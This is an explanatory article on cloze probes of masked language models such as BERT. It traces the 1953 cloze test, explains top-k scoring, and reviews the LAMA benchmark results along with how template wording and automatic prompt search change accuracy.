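# Cloze Probes of Masked Language Models: Templates, Seed Sets and Top-k Accuracy

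## What is a cloze probe, and how is one blank scored?

A cloze probe is a test of a language model, a program that learns to predict words by training on large amounts of text. The tester gives the model a sentence with a blank, such as "Birds have ___", and checks whether the expected word is among those the model rates most likely to fill the blank. Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used BERT, which Google researchers presented in 2018, or its close relatives. These are masked language models, which are trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so a sentence with a blank is the kind of input they learned from. Testers usually want to find out what a model has learned about the world, such as that Dante was born in Florence or that ravens fly, without training it further.

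### A reading test from 1953

Cloze probes take their name from the "cloze procedure", a test for people that Wilson L. Taylor introduced in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. The readability formulas then in use were based on features of the text, such as sentence length and the number of short words. According to *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026), Taylor saw that readability also depends on what readers already know and expect. So he deleted words from a passage and asked people to restore them. The standard version deletes every fifth, seventh or twelfth word from a passage of about 300 words. All the blanks are the same length, so they don't reveal how many letters are missing. The score is the percentage of blanks that readers fill with the original word.

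Taylor formed "cloze" from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the tendency to see a broken circle as whole. Gibbs (1976), in *The Cloze Procedure as a Testing and Teaching Device*, repeats one of Taylor's examples of closure in language, in which people complete "Please pass the ___" with "salt" more often than with "sodium chloride" or "blowtorch". Anyone who knows English has learned from years of use which words are more likely.

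Taylor gave no credit for synonyms. In a 1957 study he did not even accept a singular for a plural, though he forgave careless misspellings. He wanted to save work, since judging synonyms takes time. According to Gibbs, studies of the period found that crediting synonyms raised the correlation with comprehension tests only slightly, and a few extra blanks would achieve the same effect with less work. The strict rule can make the test too hard for people learning a foreign language, so many later testers accepted any word that fits the context. Saving work justifies the strict rule when the aim is to compare average scores for texts or readers over many blanks, but it does not show that any one rejected word is wrong.

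Taylor also deleted words mechanically, and he distinguished his procedure from the ordinary sentence-completion test, in which an examiner picks the missing word to check a particular piece of knowledge. By that standard, most cloze probes of language models, such as "Birds have ___", are sentence-completion tests rather than cloze tests, because their makers choose the blank on purpose.

### From a blank to a list of probabilities

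Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) turned the cloze task into a training method in *BERT*. BERT splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. The training text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million). In each passage, the procedure picks 15 percent of the token positions at random. It replaces the token with a placeholder, written [MASK], at 80 percent of those positions, puts in a random token at another 10 percent, and leaves the original token unchanged at the remaining 10 percent. About 12 percent of all tokens therefore become blanks. The model has to predict the original token at every picked position, and training adjusts its weights based on its errors.

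Devlin and colleagues included the random and unchanged tokens to reduce the mismatch between training and later uses, such as classifying sentences, where the input has no [MASK]. A cloze probe does contain [MASK], so it stays close to the training task.

For a masked position the network first computes a vector $\mathbf{h}$, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in BERT-large, the bigger of the two original models) that depends on the whole surrounding text. A learned matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and a learned vector $\mathbf{b}$ then convert it into one score per token, $\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

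$$p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{s_v}}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary. The model assigns every token in $V$ a positive probability, and these probabilities add up to one. Training lowers $-\log p(w)$ for the token $w$ that appeared in the original text, which raises that token's probability. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a ranked list.

The context includes the text after the blank. In "Birds have ___." that text is just a full stop, but it makes "hollow" a poor choice because "hollow" needs a noun after it, as in "hollow bones". A model that reads only from left to right predicts the missing word without access to the text after the blank.

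The 15 percent masking rate was more a convention than a finding. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, got better results with 40 percent for models the size of BERT-large. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, used 30 percent for ModernBERT, a redesigned successor that they trained on 2 trillion tokens with a vocabulary of 50,368. *Chinese ModernBERT with Whole-Word Masking* (2025) presents a version for Chinese. Models of this family are cheap to run, and companies still use them widely for search and classification, often choosing the original BERT. They all turn a blank into a ranked list in the same way, though a larger vocabulary means the expected word is ranked against more candidates.

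### The item "Birds have ___"

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested BERT-large on this item as part of LAMA, their collection of cloze items about facts and common sense. The item comes from an entry in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, that links birds to feathers by the relation "HasA". "Birds" is the seed word, the known word that cues the answer. "Feathers" is the gold answer, the one the answer key counts as correct.

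A template is the sentence frame that holds the subject and the mask. One template usually serves a whole relation. "X was born in Y" works for anyone with a known birthplace, and *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes the procedure: substitute the subject for X and the mask for Y. For the ConceptNet items, Petroni and colleagues instead found an existing sentence that contained both words and masked the second one. The result has the same form as a filled template. For example, "Birds have [MASK]." is "[X] have [MASK]." with "Birds" as X.

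The last choice is the candidate set, the words among which the model's answer is ranked. Petroni and colleagues used about 21,000 tokens shared by all the models in their study, and they kept only items whose gold answer is a single token. BERT-large's list began as follows.

| Rank | Token | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wings | −1.8 | 16.5% |
| 2 | nests | −3.1 | 4.5% |
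| 3 | feathers | −3.2 | 4.1% |
| 4 | died | −3.7 | 2.5% |
| 5 | eggs | −3.9 | 2.0% |

The last column is the exponential of the third, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning: $e^{-1.8} \approx 0.165$, $e^{-3.1} \approx 0.045$ and $e^{-3.2} \approx 0.041$. "Wings" is about four times as probable as "feathers". The gap between "nests" and "feathers" is very small, and may be even smaller than it appears because the published figures are given to one decimal place. The five tokens together have roughly 30 percent of the probability. The other 70 percent is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, so BERT-large gave no answer a probability close to 1.

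The item fails under the strict rule, which credits only the first-ranked token, but passes under the lenient top-ten rule, as it would with any cut-off of three or more. However, a person marking the test would be unlikely to mark "wings" wrong, since birds do have wings. Most birds also have nests and eggs at some time, and even "Birds have died" is a good English sentence, because the template doesn't require a body part or even a noun. Petroni and colleagues remove other answers that their data list as valid before ranking, but even with "wings" removed, "feathers" would still come second, behind "nests".

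The failure at rank one shows only that BERT-large ranked another word above the one in the database entry. It doesn't settle whether the model has the fact about feathers, though ranking the word third among some 21,000 candidates is decent evidence that it has at least the association. Exact scoring suited Taylor's purpose, which was to compare passages. It is much harder to justify when a tester uses a single blank to check for a particular fact.

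The 16.5 percent is the weight the model gives "wings" relative to the rest of its vocabulary, not an estimate that about one person in six would say it. Psychologists call the share of people who fill a blank with a given word its cloze probability. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, compared model probabilities with cloze probabilities on 3,085 English sentences, each with at least 100 human answers. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", people most often wrote "hive", then "swarm" and "bee". RoBERTa, a masked language model from 2019, ranked "swarm" first, "bee" second and "hive" third. If "hive" were the gold answer, this item would be scored like the birds item. Across the whole set, most of the models tested gave the human answers too little probability, by several orders of magnitude. A cloze score uses only the order of the model's probabilities.

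### Top-k accuracy

A probe contains hundreds or thousands of items, and the usual summary is top-k accuracy, also called accuracy at k. Let $N$ be the number of items and $r_i$ the rank of the gold answer for item $i$ (the best rank, if the key allows several). Then

$$\text{accuracy at } k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \le k]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the gold answer's rank is at most $k$, and 0 otherwise. For "Birds have ___" the rank is 3, so the item adds 0 to the sum at $k = 1$ and 1 at $k = 10$. It makes no difference to the score whether a gold answer is second or tenth when $k$ is 10, or whether it is second or twenty-thousandth when $k$ is 1.

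Petroni and colleagues printed BERT-large's top five tokens for ten randomly picked ConceptNet items, including the birds item. The gold answer came first once, for "Ravens can ___" ("fly"). It came third four times, fourth once and fifth twice. It was missing from the top five for the other two items, "Time is ___", where the gold answer was "finite" and the model predicted "short", and "Skills can be ___", where the gold answer was "taught" and the model predicted "acquired". Accuracy is therefore 10 percent at one, 50 percent at three and 80 percent at five. Ten items are far too few to rate a model by, but they show how much the choice of $k$ can change the same model's score.

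Many papers, including that of Petroni and colleagues, call top-k accuracy "precision at k" or P@k. The name can be misleading because in information retrieval, the study of search engines, precision is the fraction of retrieved documents that are relevant (Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, *Retrieval Evaluation*). In an exercise from the University of Mannheim's *Evaluation in IR* (2020), a system returns six documents, of which the second and fourth are relevant. Precision over the six is 2/6, or 33 percent. Top-k accuracy for the same list is 0 at $k = 1$ and 1 at every cut-off from two onwards, because it requires only one relevant document in the top k.

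In retrieval, precision at ten is the fraction of the top ten results that are correct, so it cannot exceed 10 percent when an item has a single gold answer. In a paper on cloze probes, a "precision at ten" of 60 percent instead means that the gold answer was in the top ten for 60 percent of the items. The top five words for the birds item include one correct word by the answer key and perhaps four by a generous human judge, but accuracy at five is 1 on either count. With one gold answer per item, the cloze measure is the same as what retrieval researchers call recall, the fraction of all relevant documents that the system found.

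### Cloze probes and probing classifiers

The word "probe" has a second meaning in this field. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probing classifier as a separate small model that a researcher trains on the internal vectors of the model under study. For example, it might learn to predict from a word's vector whether the word is a noun or a verb. If it succeeds, the researcher concludes that the vectors carry that information.

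Suppose the classifier reaches 87.8 percent. Some of that success may come from memorising its training examples, with little help from the vectors. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of classifier on randomly assigned labels, where memorising is the only way to do well, and subtracting that score from the first. They called the difference selectivity. If the classifier scored 80 percent on the random labels, its selectivity would be only 7.8 points. The more flexible, non-linear classifiers tended to have high accuracy but low selectivity.

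A cloze probe usually trains nothing. It reads the answer from the output layer the model learned in its original training, so a correct answer cannot come from a separately trained classifier. Belinkov discusses another objection to such classifiers, which is that they can find information in the vectors that the model never uses for its own predictions. A cloze probe avoids this objection because it scores those predictions. However, it detects only knowledge that the model can express as a word in a gap, and it misses knowledge that the chosen sentence fails to bring out. Petroni and colleagues found both better and worse wordings than their own for some relations, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on what the models know.

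## What did the LAMA probe test in 2019, and what did it find?

The birds item comes from LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni and colleagues presented at a conference in Hong Kong in November 2019. Many later cloze probes copy its design or try to correct it. According to *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025), some filter LAMA's own items, as LAMA-UHN does, while others apply its method to particular domains, as BioLAMA and Legal-LAMA do.

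Petroni and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Filling a knowledge base from text requires a chain of programs that find names, work out which person or place each name refers to, and classify the relations between them, and an error at one step carries over into the next. If a language model could complete "Dante was born in ___", users could query it without building these programs.

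"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" counts a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the masked object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. In the main results, a prediction is correct only if the model ranks that object first. The definition doesn't cover how the model arrives at the word or whether it would give the same answer if the sentence were worded differently.

### Four sources of facts

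Google-RE is a set of about 60,000 facts extracted by hand from Wikipedia. LAMA uses three of its five relations: place of birth, date of birth and place of death. It leaves out the other two because their answers are mostly longer than one token. T-REx is larger and more varied. It automatically links triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, to Wikipedia sentences that express them. Its creators measured the accuracy of these links at 97.8 percent on a test set. LAMA takes 41 relations from T-REx, with at most 1,000 facts for each.

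For both sources, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation by hand. For ConceptNet, they instead masked existing sentences, picking one at random if several fitted a triple. The last source is SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They chose 305 questions that make sense without the passage and rewrote each as a statement with a gap, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

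The blank always stands for the object. A tester can ask about the subject by adding the reverse relation. For example, LAMA has both "capital" and "capital of".

The study covered six models: BERT-base, BERT-large, two versions of ELMo (an earlier model that reads text in each direction separately and combines the results), and two left-to-right models (fairseq-fconv and Transformer-XL). ELMo's vocabulary, at about 800,000 tokens, was far larger than BERT's, so every model ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all six shared.

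### The baselines

A score of 30 percent is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline in LAMA ignores the subject and always ranks a relation's most common answers first. It takes its frequencies from the test answers themselves, so its score is the highest a model could reach by making the same guess for every subject. That score is high for some relations, such as "continent", where the answer to 72 percent of the items is Antarctica. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) explain in *BEAR* that this is because Wikidata has entries for many small islands near Antarctica.

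A second baseline is a relation-extraction system, a program that reads sentences and outputs triples. Petroni and colleagues gave it the sentences that express the test facts. In one version, the system had to match names by exact spelling, and it scored only 6.1 percent on T-REx. The other version was very generous to the baseline because an "oracle" did the matching. If the system extracted any triple with the right relation from a sentence, the oracle linked that triple to the correct subject and object, even if the system had picked out the wrong ones.

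### Accuracy at rank one

The table gives accuracy at one in percent.

| Source | Facts | Relations | Frequency baseline | Relation extraction with oracle | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 3 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 41 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| T-REx, 1-to-1 | 937 | 2 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, N-to-1 | 20,006 | 23 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, N-to-M | 13,096 | 16 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
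| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 16 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | – | 17.4 |

On T-REx, BERT-large came within 1.5 points of a system that was given the relevant sentences and help from an oracle. On Google-RE it beat that system but scored only 10.5 percent overall, and just 1.4 percent on dates of birth. On SQuAD it scored well below the 37.5 percent achieved by DrQA, a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia.

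BERT-large's training data probably included the same Wikipedia sentences that the relation extraction system used, so the comparison between them is less uneven than it looks. BERT-large was also trained on far more text. When Petroni and colleagues gave the extraction system another 103 million words, its results did not change significantly.

The four models outside the BERT family all scored below the frequency baseline on T-REx, and the best of them, Transformer-XL, reached 18.3 percent. Transformer-XL was trained on only about a thirtieth as much text as BERT, but the amount of text can't fully explain the results. The larger ELMo was trained on more words than BERT (5.5 billion against 3.3 billion) and scored 7.1 percent. The study compared finished models rather than training methods, so it doesn't show which difference between them mattered.

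Masked language models have improved little on tests of this kind since then. BEAR, Wiland and colleagues' 2024 successor to LAMA, has a model choose among complete statements, one for each possible answer. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) reports BEAR scores of 19.3 percent for BERT-large and 22.0 percent for ModernBERT-large. Llama-3.1-8B, a left-to-right model more than twenty times as large, scored 62.2 percent. Researchers also still test newer models on T-REx facts. In *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), SmolLM2, a left-to-right model with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 57.2 percent of the paper's T-REx statements exactly, but the set-up differs too much from LAMA's to compare this result directly with the 2019 scores.

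### Why the T-REx scores differ so much

In a 1-to-1 relation, each subject has one object and each object belongs to one subject, as with countries and capitals. In an N-to-1 relation, many subjects share an object, as many people share a place of birth. In an N-to-M relation, a subject can also have several objects, as a country can border several others. BERT-large's accuracy is 74.5 percent on 1-to-1 relations, 34.2 percent on N-to-1 and 24.3 percent on N-to-M, but these figures alone don't show that the type of relation determines how well the model does.

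However, the 1-to-1 group contains only "capital" and "capital of", as Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, point out, so the 74.5 percent covers only capitals. That score is impressive, since a fixed guess gets 1.8 percent, but capitals are probably among the easiest facts to learn from text, and a few items give the answer away ("The capital of Sarajevo Canton is ___").

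These two relations also affect the total. LAMA averages over relations, not over facts, so each relation counts for one forty-first however many facts it has:

$$\frac{2 \times 74.5 + 23 \times 34.2 + 16 \times 24.3}{41} = 32.3$$

Without the two capital relations, the same calculation over the remaining 39 gives BERT-large 30.1 percent, the frequency baseline 23.1 percent and relation extraction 35.0 percent. BERT-large nearly tied with relation extraction in good part because the extraction system did badly on those two relations.

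N-to-M relations are hard partly because the test accepts only one object even when many would be true. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", the gold answer was Uganda, but BERT-large ranked India first and Uganda second. Even a person who knew all of Kenya's diplomatic partners could only guess which one was the gold answer. The later LM-KBC challenges, as *REAP* (2026) describes them, require the whole set of objects, which may be empty or contain one or many.

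The relation types still explain only a small part of the spread. Zhong and colleagues list the accuracy of BERT-base, which scored 31.1 percent on T-REx overall, for each relation with LAMA's templates:

| Relation | Type | Accuracy at one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| manufacturer | N-to-1 | 85.5 |
| native language | N-to-1 | 72.2 |
| place of birth | N-to-1 | 21.1 |
| position played on team | N-to-1 | 0.5 |
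| applies to jurisdiction | N-to-M | 70.5 |
| shares border with | N-to-M | 13.7 |
| diplomatic relation | N-to-M | 2.8 |
| country of citizenship | N-to-M | 0.0 |

The range within each type is much wider than the gap between their averages. Manufacturers are easy to predict partly because the product's name often contains the answer, as in "BMW E9 is produced by ___".

The zero for citizenship has a different cause, a mismatch between the template and the answer key. LAMA's template, "[X] is [MASK] citizen", calls for an adjective such as "Norwegian", but the answer key has the country's name. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT-base predicted "Danish", the wrong nationality but the right kind of word. With prompts from a later project, such as "[X] is a citizen of [MASK]", BERT-base's accuracy on the relation was 41.5 percent. That change would raise its average over the 16 N-to-M relations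 by 2.6 points.

### Is the score a lower bound?

Petroni and colleagues justified treating a score from one fixed template as a lower bound by comparing the template to the relation identifier in a knowledge base. A knowledge base that calls a relation "works-for" returns nothing for the query "is-working-for", even if it contains the fact.

BERT-base's score of zero on the citizenship relation was clearly far too low, because the model had learned an association that it produced with one sentence but not with another.

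But the argument only covers bad templates that hide facts a model knows, not lucky guesses that make it appear to know facts it doesn't. A fixed guess for each relation can reach 22.0 percent on T-REx, so guessing may account for a fair number of the correct answers. The score is a lower bound on how many of the test's facts the model could complete if each had its best wording. It is a lower bound on knowledge only if every correct completion counts as knowledge.

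Searching for better wordings raises the score but makes it harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues replaced the words of each template with vectors and trained these on up to 1,000 other facts of the same relation, which raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1 to 48.6 percent. They also trained vectors in the same way for a network with BERT's design but random weights, which cannot contain any facts. This network still got 19.9 percent right on a slightly smaller test set, almost entirely by giving the most common answer for each relation. The vectors had picked up information about the answers during their own training, so scores obtained with them are no longer a safe lower bound on what BERT learned from its original training.

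Nobody fitted LAMA's hand-written templates to a training set like this, so that objection doesn't apply to them. But Zhong and colleagues used their controls to sort LAMA's T-REx facts into about 10,500 "easy" ones, which at least one of three simple or randomly initialised models could predict after training on similar facts, and about 23,500 "hard" ones. With LAMA's own templates, BERT-base got 41.5 percent of the easy facts and 24.3 percent of the hard ones right. The score on the hard facts is better evidence that BERT had learned particular facts, although some hard facts may also follow from patterns that the three models missed.

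### What went with correct answers

Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT-large might not have succeeded on Google-RE "for the right reasons". It might have learned which objects tend to appear near which subjects, without using what the sentences state about them. In the example training data in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022), Chicago is the place that appears most often with Obama. A model that followed these counts and ignored "born" would therefore complete "Barack Obama was born in ___" with Chicago. The paper's analysis of 32 models found that such counts influence predictions.

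Petroni and colleagues examined what correlated with BERT-large's accuracy at one on T-REx. BERT's exact training text was not available, so they counted mentions of subjects and objects in a copy they assembled from the same sources. Accuracy rose with the number of mentions of the object, but not of the subject. It also rose with the similarity between the subject's and object's word vectors, and slightly with the number of tokens in the subject.

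We would expect this difference between objects and subjects if BERT defaults to familiar answers. If reading more about a person were enough to teach BERT the facts about them, mentions of the subject should have helped too. But neither count measures how often the text states the fact, and a common object may appear in more statements of fact. Researchers can now count more directly using OLMo, a family of models with public training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether OLMo recalls it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74 between how often the subject and object occur together and OLMo-7B's accuracy when the prompt includes five solved examples.

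Accuracy in LAMA also had a strong positive correlation with the log probability of the model's first answer. For "Adolphe Adam died in ___", BERT-large gave the correct answer, Paris, a log probability of −0.5, or about 61 percent, and the runner-up, London, 3 percent. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome above the correct answer, Florence, though both log probabilities rounded to −1.8.

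A tester could use this to decide which answers to trust more, but not to read a probability as the chance that an answer is right. On BEAR, Kissling and colleagues converted each model's scores for the possible answers into a confidence in its chosen answer. Confidence and accuracy differed by an average of about 45 percentage points for BERT-large and about 9 for Llama-3.1-8B. The masked models were generally overconfident.

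## How are templates written, and how much does their wording matter?

LAMA has one hand-written template for each T-REx relation, so a single badly worded one, such as the citizenship template, can sharply lower a relation's score. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed several automatic ways to find better templates. Unlike writing templates by hand, these methods all need known facts to learn from. Most of the experiments used BERT-base.

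### Writing by hand

With a hand-written template, every available fact can go into the test, and anyone can read the template and judge what it asks.

Some of LAMA's templates are faulty. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) lists all the templates with their accuracy. Four relations share the template "[X] is located in ___": a place's administrative region, its country, its continent and a more general "location". For "Snowdon is located in ___", the gold answer is Europe. BERT-base answered Wales, which is also true, and nothing in the sentence indicates that the answer should be a continent.

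Hand-written templates do well where a relation has one obvious phrasing. For example, "[X] was born in ___" scored 21.1 percent, while the template that Shin and colleagues' search program found for the same relation scored 19.9 percent.

### Mining and paraphrasing

A model may have learned a fact from sentences that look nothing like the tester's template. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore collected many templates for each relation and used known facts to choose among them.

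Researchers have mined some templates from Wikipedia. They started from known pairs of subject and object, found sentences that contain both, and assumed that these sentences express the relation. The words between the two names become the template, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "[X] was born in ___". This fails for "The capital of France is Paris", where the important word, "capital", comes before both names. For such sentences they used a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to find the shortest chain of words linking the names. The text spanning that chain becomes the template, in this case "capital of [X] is ___". Sentences that contain both names often don't express the relation, so mining can produce useless templates such as "[X], ___".

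They made other templates by translating existing ones into German and back. Seven candidate translations in each direction gave 49 versions of each template, which they ranked by round-trip probability. They kept up to 40 templates per relation from each method.

To choose among the templates $t$ for a relation, they measured accuracy at one on a training set $R$ of subject–object pairs $(x, y)$:

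$$A(t) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} P(y' \mid x, t)\Big]$$

Here $\arg\max$ is the model's top answer, and the template with the highest $A(t)$ is selected. The training sets averaged about 950 pairs per relation, and none of these pairs occurs in LAMA's T-REx test.

The best single templates raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1 to 34.1 percent and BERT-large's from 32.3 to 39.4 percent. BERT-base's gain seems to come from common answers. When Jiang and colleagues weighted every distinct answer equally, regardless of how many facts it belonged to, the same method scored 22.8 percent, matching the hand-written templates.

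Combining templates worked better. Each possible answer $y$ gets the score

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i)$$

with weights $w_i$ that add up to one and that the training pairs determine. Because the formula adds logarithms, an answer loses heavily if even one template with a sizeable weight makes it very improbable. This brought BERT-base to 39.6 percent and BERT-large to 43.9 percent.

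For 52.6 percent of the facts, at least one template in BERT-base's pool produced the gold answer. A tester could reach that figure only by knowing in advance which template to use for each fact, and some of those answers are probably correct by chance.

### Searching for trigger tokens

AutoPrompt, the method of Shin and colleagues, gives up on readable English. Its templates consist of the subject, five or seven "trigger tokens", the blank and a full stop. All the trigger positions start out as mask tokens, and the program then improves them one at a time. For a given position it estimates how much each token $w$ in the vocabulary would raise the log probability of the gold answers:

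$$\mathbf{e}_w^{\top}\, \nabla \log P(y \mid x, t)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_w$ is the model's input vector for $w$, and the gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which changing the vector at that position would help most. This is only a linear approximation, so the program tries the most promising tokens and keeps the one that works best. At the end, it returns the template that did best on a separate set of development facts.

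The search used up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of them in the test set, split 80/20 between training and development. Shin and colleagues excluded proper nouns and gold answers from the trigger positions to keep the search from putting a common answer in the template. BERT-base reached 42.9 percent with five trigger tokens and 43.3 percent with seven. For citizenship, the search produced "[X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___", which scores about 46 percent. Some of these words are clearly connected with nationality, but a person would be unlikely to think of the whole string.

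### Learning vectors

A model converts every input token into a vector before doing anything else, and in BERT-base this vector has 768 numbers. AutoPrompt can use only vectors that belong to real tokens. OptiPrompt, the method Zhong and colleagues used to replace words with trained vectors, drops that restriction. It keeps the model's own weights fixed and adjusts the template's vectors to minimise

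$$L = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, t)$$

where $D$ is a set of 800 training facts for the relation, with another 200 for development. This has the same form as the loss in BERT's original training, but here only the template changes.

The vectors' starting values affect accuracy slightly. Five vectors with random starting values reached 47.6 percent, while vectors that started as the words of LAMA's own templates, such as "is" and "citizen", reached 48.6 percent. Both OptiPrompt and AutoPrompt need the model's gradients, so neither works with a model available only through an online interface.

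The table compares the methods on BERT-base, in percent.

| Method | Known facts per relation | Accuracy at one | Accuracy at one, capitals only | Accuracy at ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (LAMA) | none | 31.1 | 68.0 | 59.5 |
| Best single template, Jiang and colleagues | about 950 | 34.1 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| Weighted combination, Jiang and colleagues | about 950 | 39.6 | – | – |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | up to 1,000 | 42.9 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
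| OptiPrompt | up to 1,000 | 48.6 | 59.6 | – |

Accuracy at ten rises along with accuracy at one, so lenient scoring doesn't remove the effect of wording. On the two capital relations, the hand-written templates beat every automatic method in the table. Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few wordings work well for capitals and that a search easily misses them.

The overall gains also overstate how many more facts the new templates retrieve, because trained templates pick up which answers are common. On the "hard" facts, which Zhong and colleagues' simple models could not predict, AutoPrompt scored 26.7 percent and OptiPrompt 33.0, compared with 24.3 for the hand-written templates. According to a survey, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a better template may simply be closer to the model's training text. That would be a legitimate gain. The survey recommends search methods that produce templates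 people can read and inspect.

### One-word changes

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, changing "[X] plays in ___ position" to "[X] plays at ___ position" raised accuracy by 23.2 points. For the country where a work originated, changing "was created in" to "was made in" raised accuracy by 10.8 points, and changing it to "is created in" raised it by 10.0. Across pairs of templates, the size of the edit correlated only weakly (0.25) with the share of facts on which just one template succeeded.

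A change in wording can raise accuracy without improving the question. LAMA's template for the office a person held is "[X] has the position of ___". Adding "a" before the blank raised BERT-base's accuracy from 8.0 to 16.1 percent. But Zhong and colleagues found that it also raised the share of people for whom BERT answered "bishop" from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, although only 27.3 percent of the people in the test were bishops. At least part of the improvement came from giving one common answer more often.

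### "Is a" and "is a type of"

Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, tested whether BERT-base could name the category a word belongs to, such as "fruit" for "apple", using 863 everyday words from 25 categories. With prompts of the form "An apple is a ___", the model's top prediction was the right category 30.3 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 16.2 percent with the more precise wording "is a type of" and rose to 48.3 percent with "A ___, such as an apple".

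Part of the gap between "is a" and "is a type of" arises because BERT often repeated the word it was given. When Hanna and Mareček removed that word from the answers, "is a" rose to 38.7 percent and "is a type of" to 31.4 percent, which halved the gap. They suggest that "is a type of" does worse because it is rarer in BERT's training text.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Jain and Espinosa Anke (2022), in *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models*, found the opposite order. They tested terms from science, the environment, food and equipment, and used the F-score, which combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of correct links found. "Is a type of" scored 25.5 and "is a" scored 7.4, although "is a" occurs more than 600 times as often in BERT's training text. Dropping "of" from "is a type of" lowered the score to 1.0.

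The two studies use different words, answer keys and scoring, so comparing them can't show why the order reversed. Someone who tested only one collection would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

*RaTE* (Gao and Langlais, 2023) uses masked language models to check taxonomies (trees of categories) built from restaurant reviews. One link in such a tree puts "shrimp" under "seafood", and the paper tests that link with eleven templates, including the eight below.

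| Template | First five answers | Rank of "seafood" |
|---|---|---|
| shrimp is a ___ | joke, must, winner, favorite, hit | 959 |
| shrimp is an ___ | option, issue, experience, art, order | 4,407 |
| shrimp is a kind of ___ | joke, thing, dish, treat, disappointment | 146 |
| shrimp is a type of ___ | dish, thing, food, sauce, seafood | 5 |
| ___ such as shrimp | sides, food, seafood, fish, shrimp | 3 |
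| A ___ such as shrimp | lot, variety, side, combination, protein | 40 |
| An ___ such as shrimp | ingredient, item, option, order, animal | 197 |
| My favorite ___ is shrimp | dish, thing, part, item, roll | 16 |

"Kind" and "type" mean nearly the same thing here, but "seafood" ranks 146th with "kind" and 5th with "type". "Is a kind of" could begin a complaint in a review, where "joke" is a natural completion. The "such as" template without an article produces mostly food words.

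"Seafood" ranks first for none of the eleven templates and in the top ten for three. Gao and Langlais accept a link if the category appears in the top ten for at least one template. That is reasonable for finding out whether a link is plausible, but it would be a very lenient test of a model, since eleven templates allow up to 110 different answers.

### Articles, plurals, the blank and the full stop

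Some of the differences in the shrimp table come from grammar. "Seafood" doesn't normally take an article, so "shrimp is a seafood" and "a seafood such as shrimp" are awkward even though the fact is right. Hanna and Mareček's template "is a ___" doesn't fit "animal" and "instrument", which need "an". They tried averaging the predictions for "is a", "is an" and "is a type of", which let BERT produce both words, but accuracy hardly changed (29.8 percent). Plural templates ("apples are ___") would avoid articles altogether, but they couldn't use them because BERT's vocabulary splits many plural category names into several tokens and the test had a single blank.

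The position of the blank determines what kinds of word can fill it. For "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first and the correct answer, Microsoft, second. With a template that Jiang and colleagues mined, "___ released the DirectX", it ranked Microsoft first, followed by "They" and "It". When the blank starts a sentence, the model is more likely to predict pronouns, which are grammatical but can never be gold answers.

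A blank in the middle can also lead a model to complete a stock phrase. On a second, harder set of 1,500 terms, Hanna and Mareček found that "My favorite ___ is [X]" produced "word" as the first answer for 305 terms. The "such as" template often produced "few" for cities, as in "a few, such as Minneapolis". A probe that compares masked and left-to-right models on the same sentences also needs its blanks at the end.

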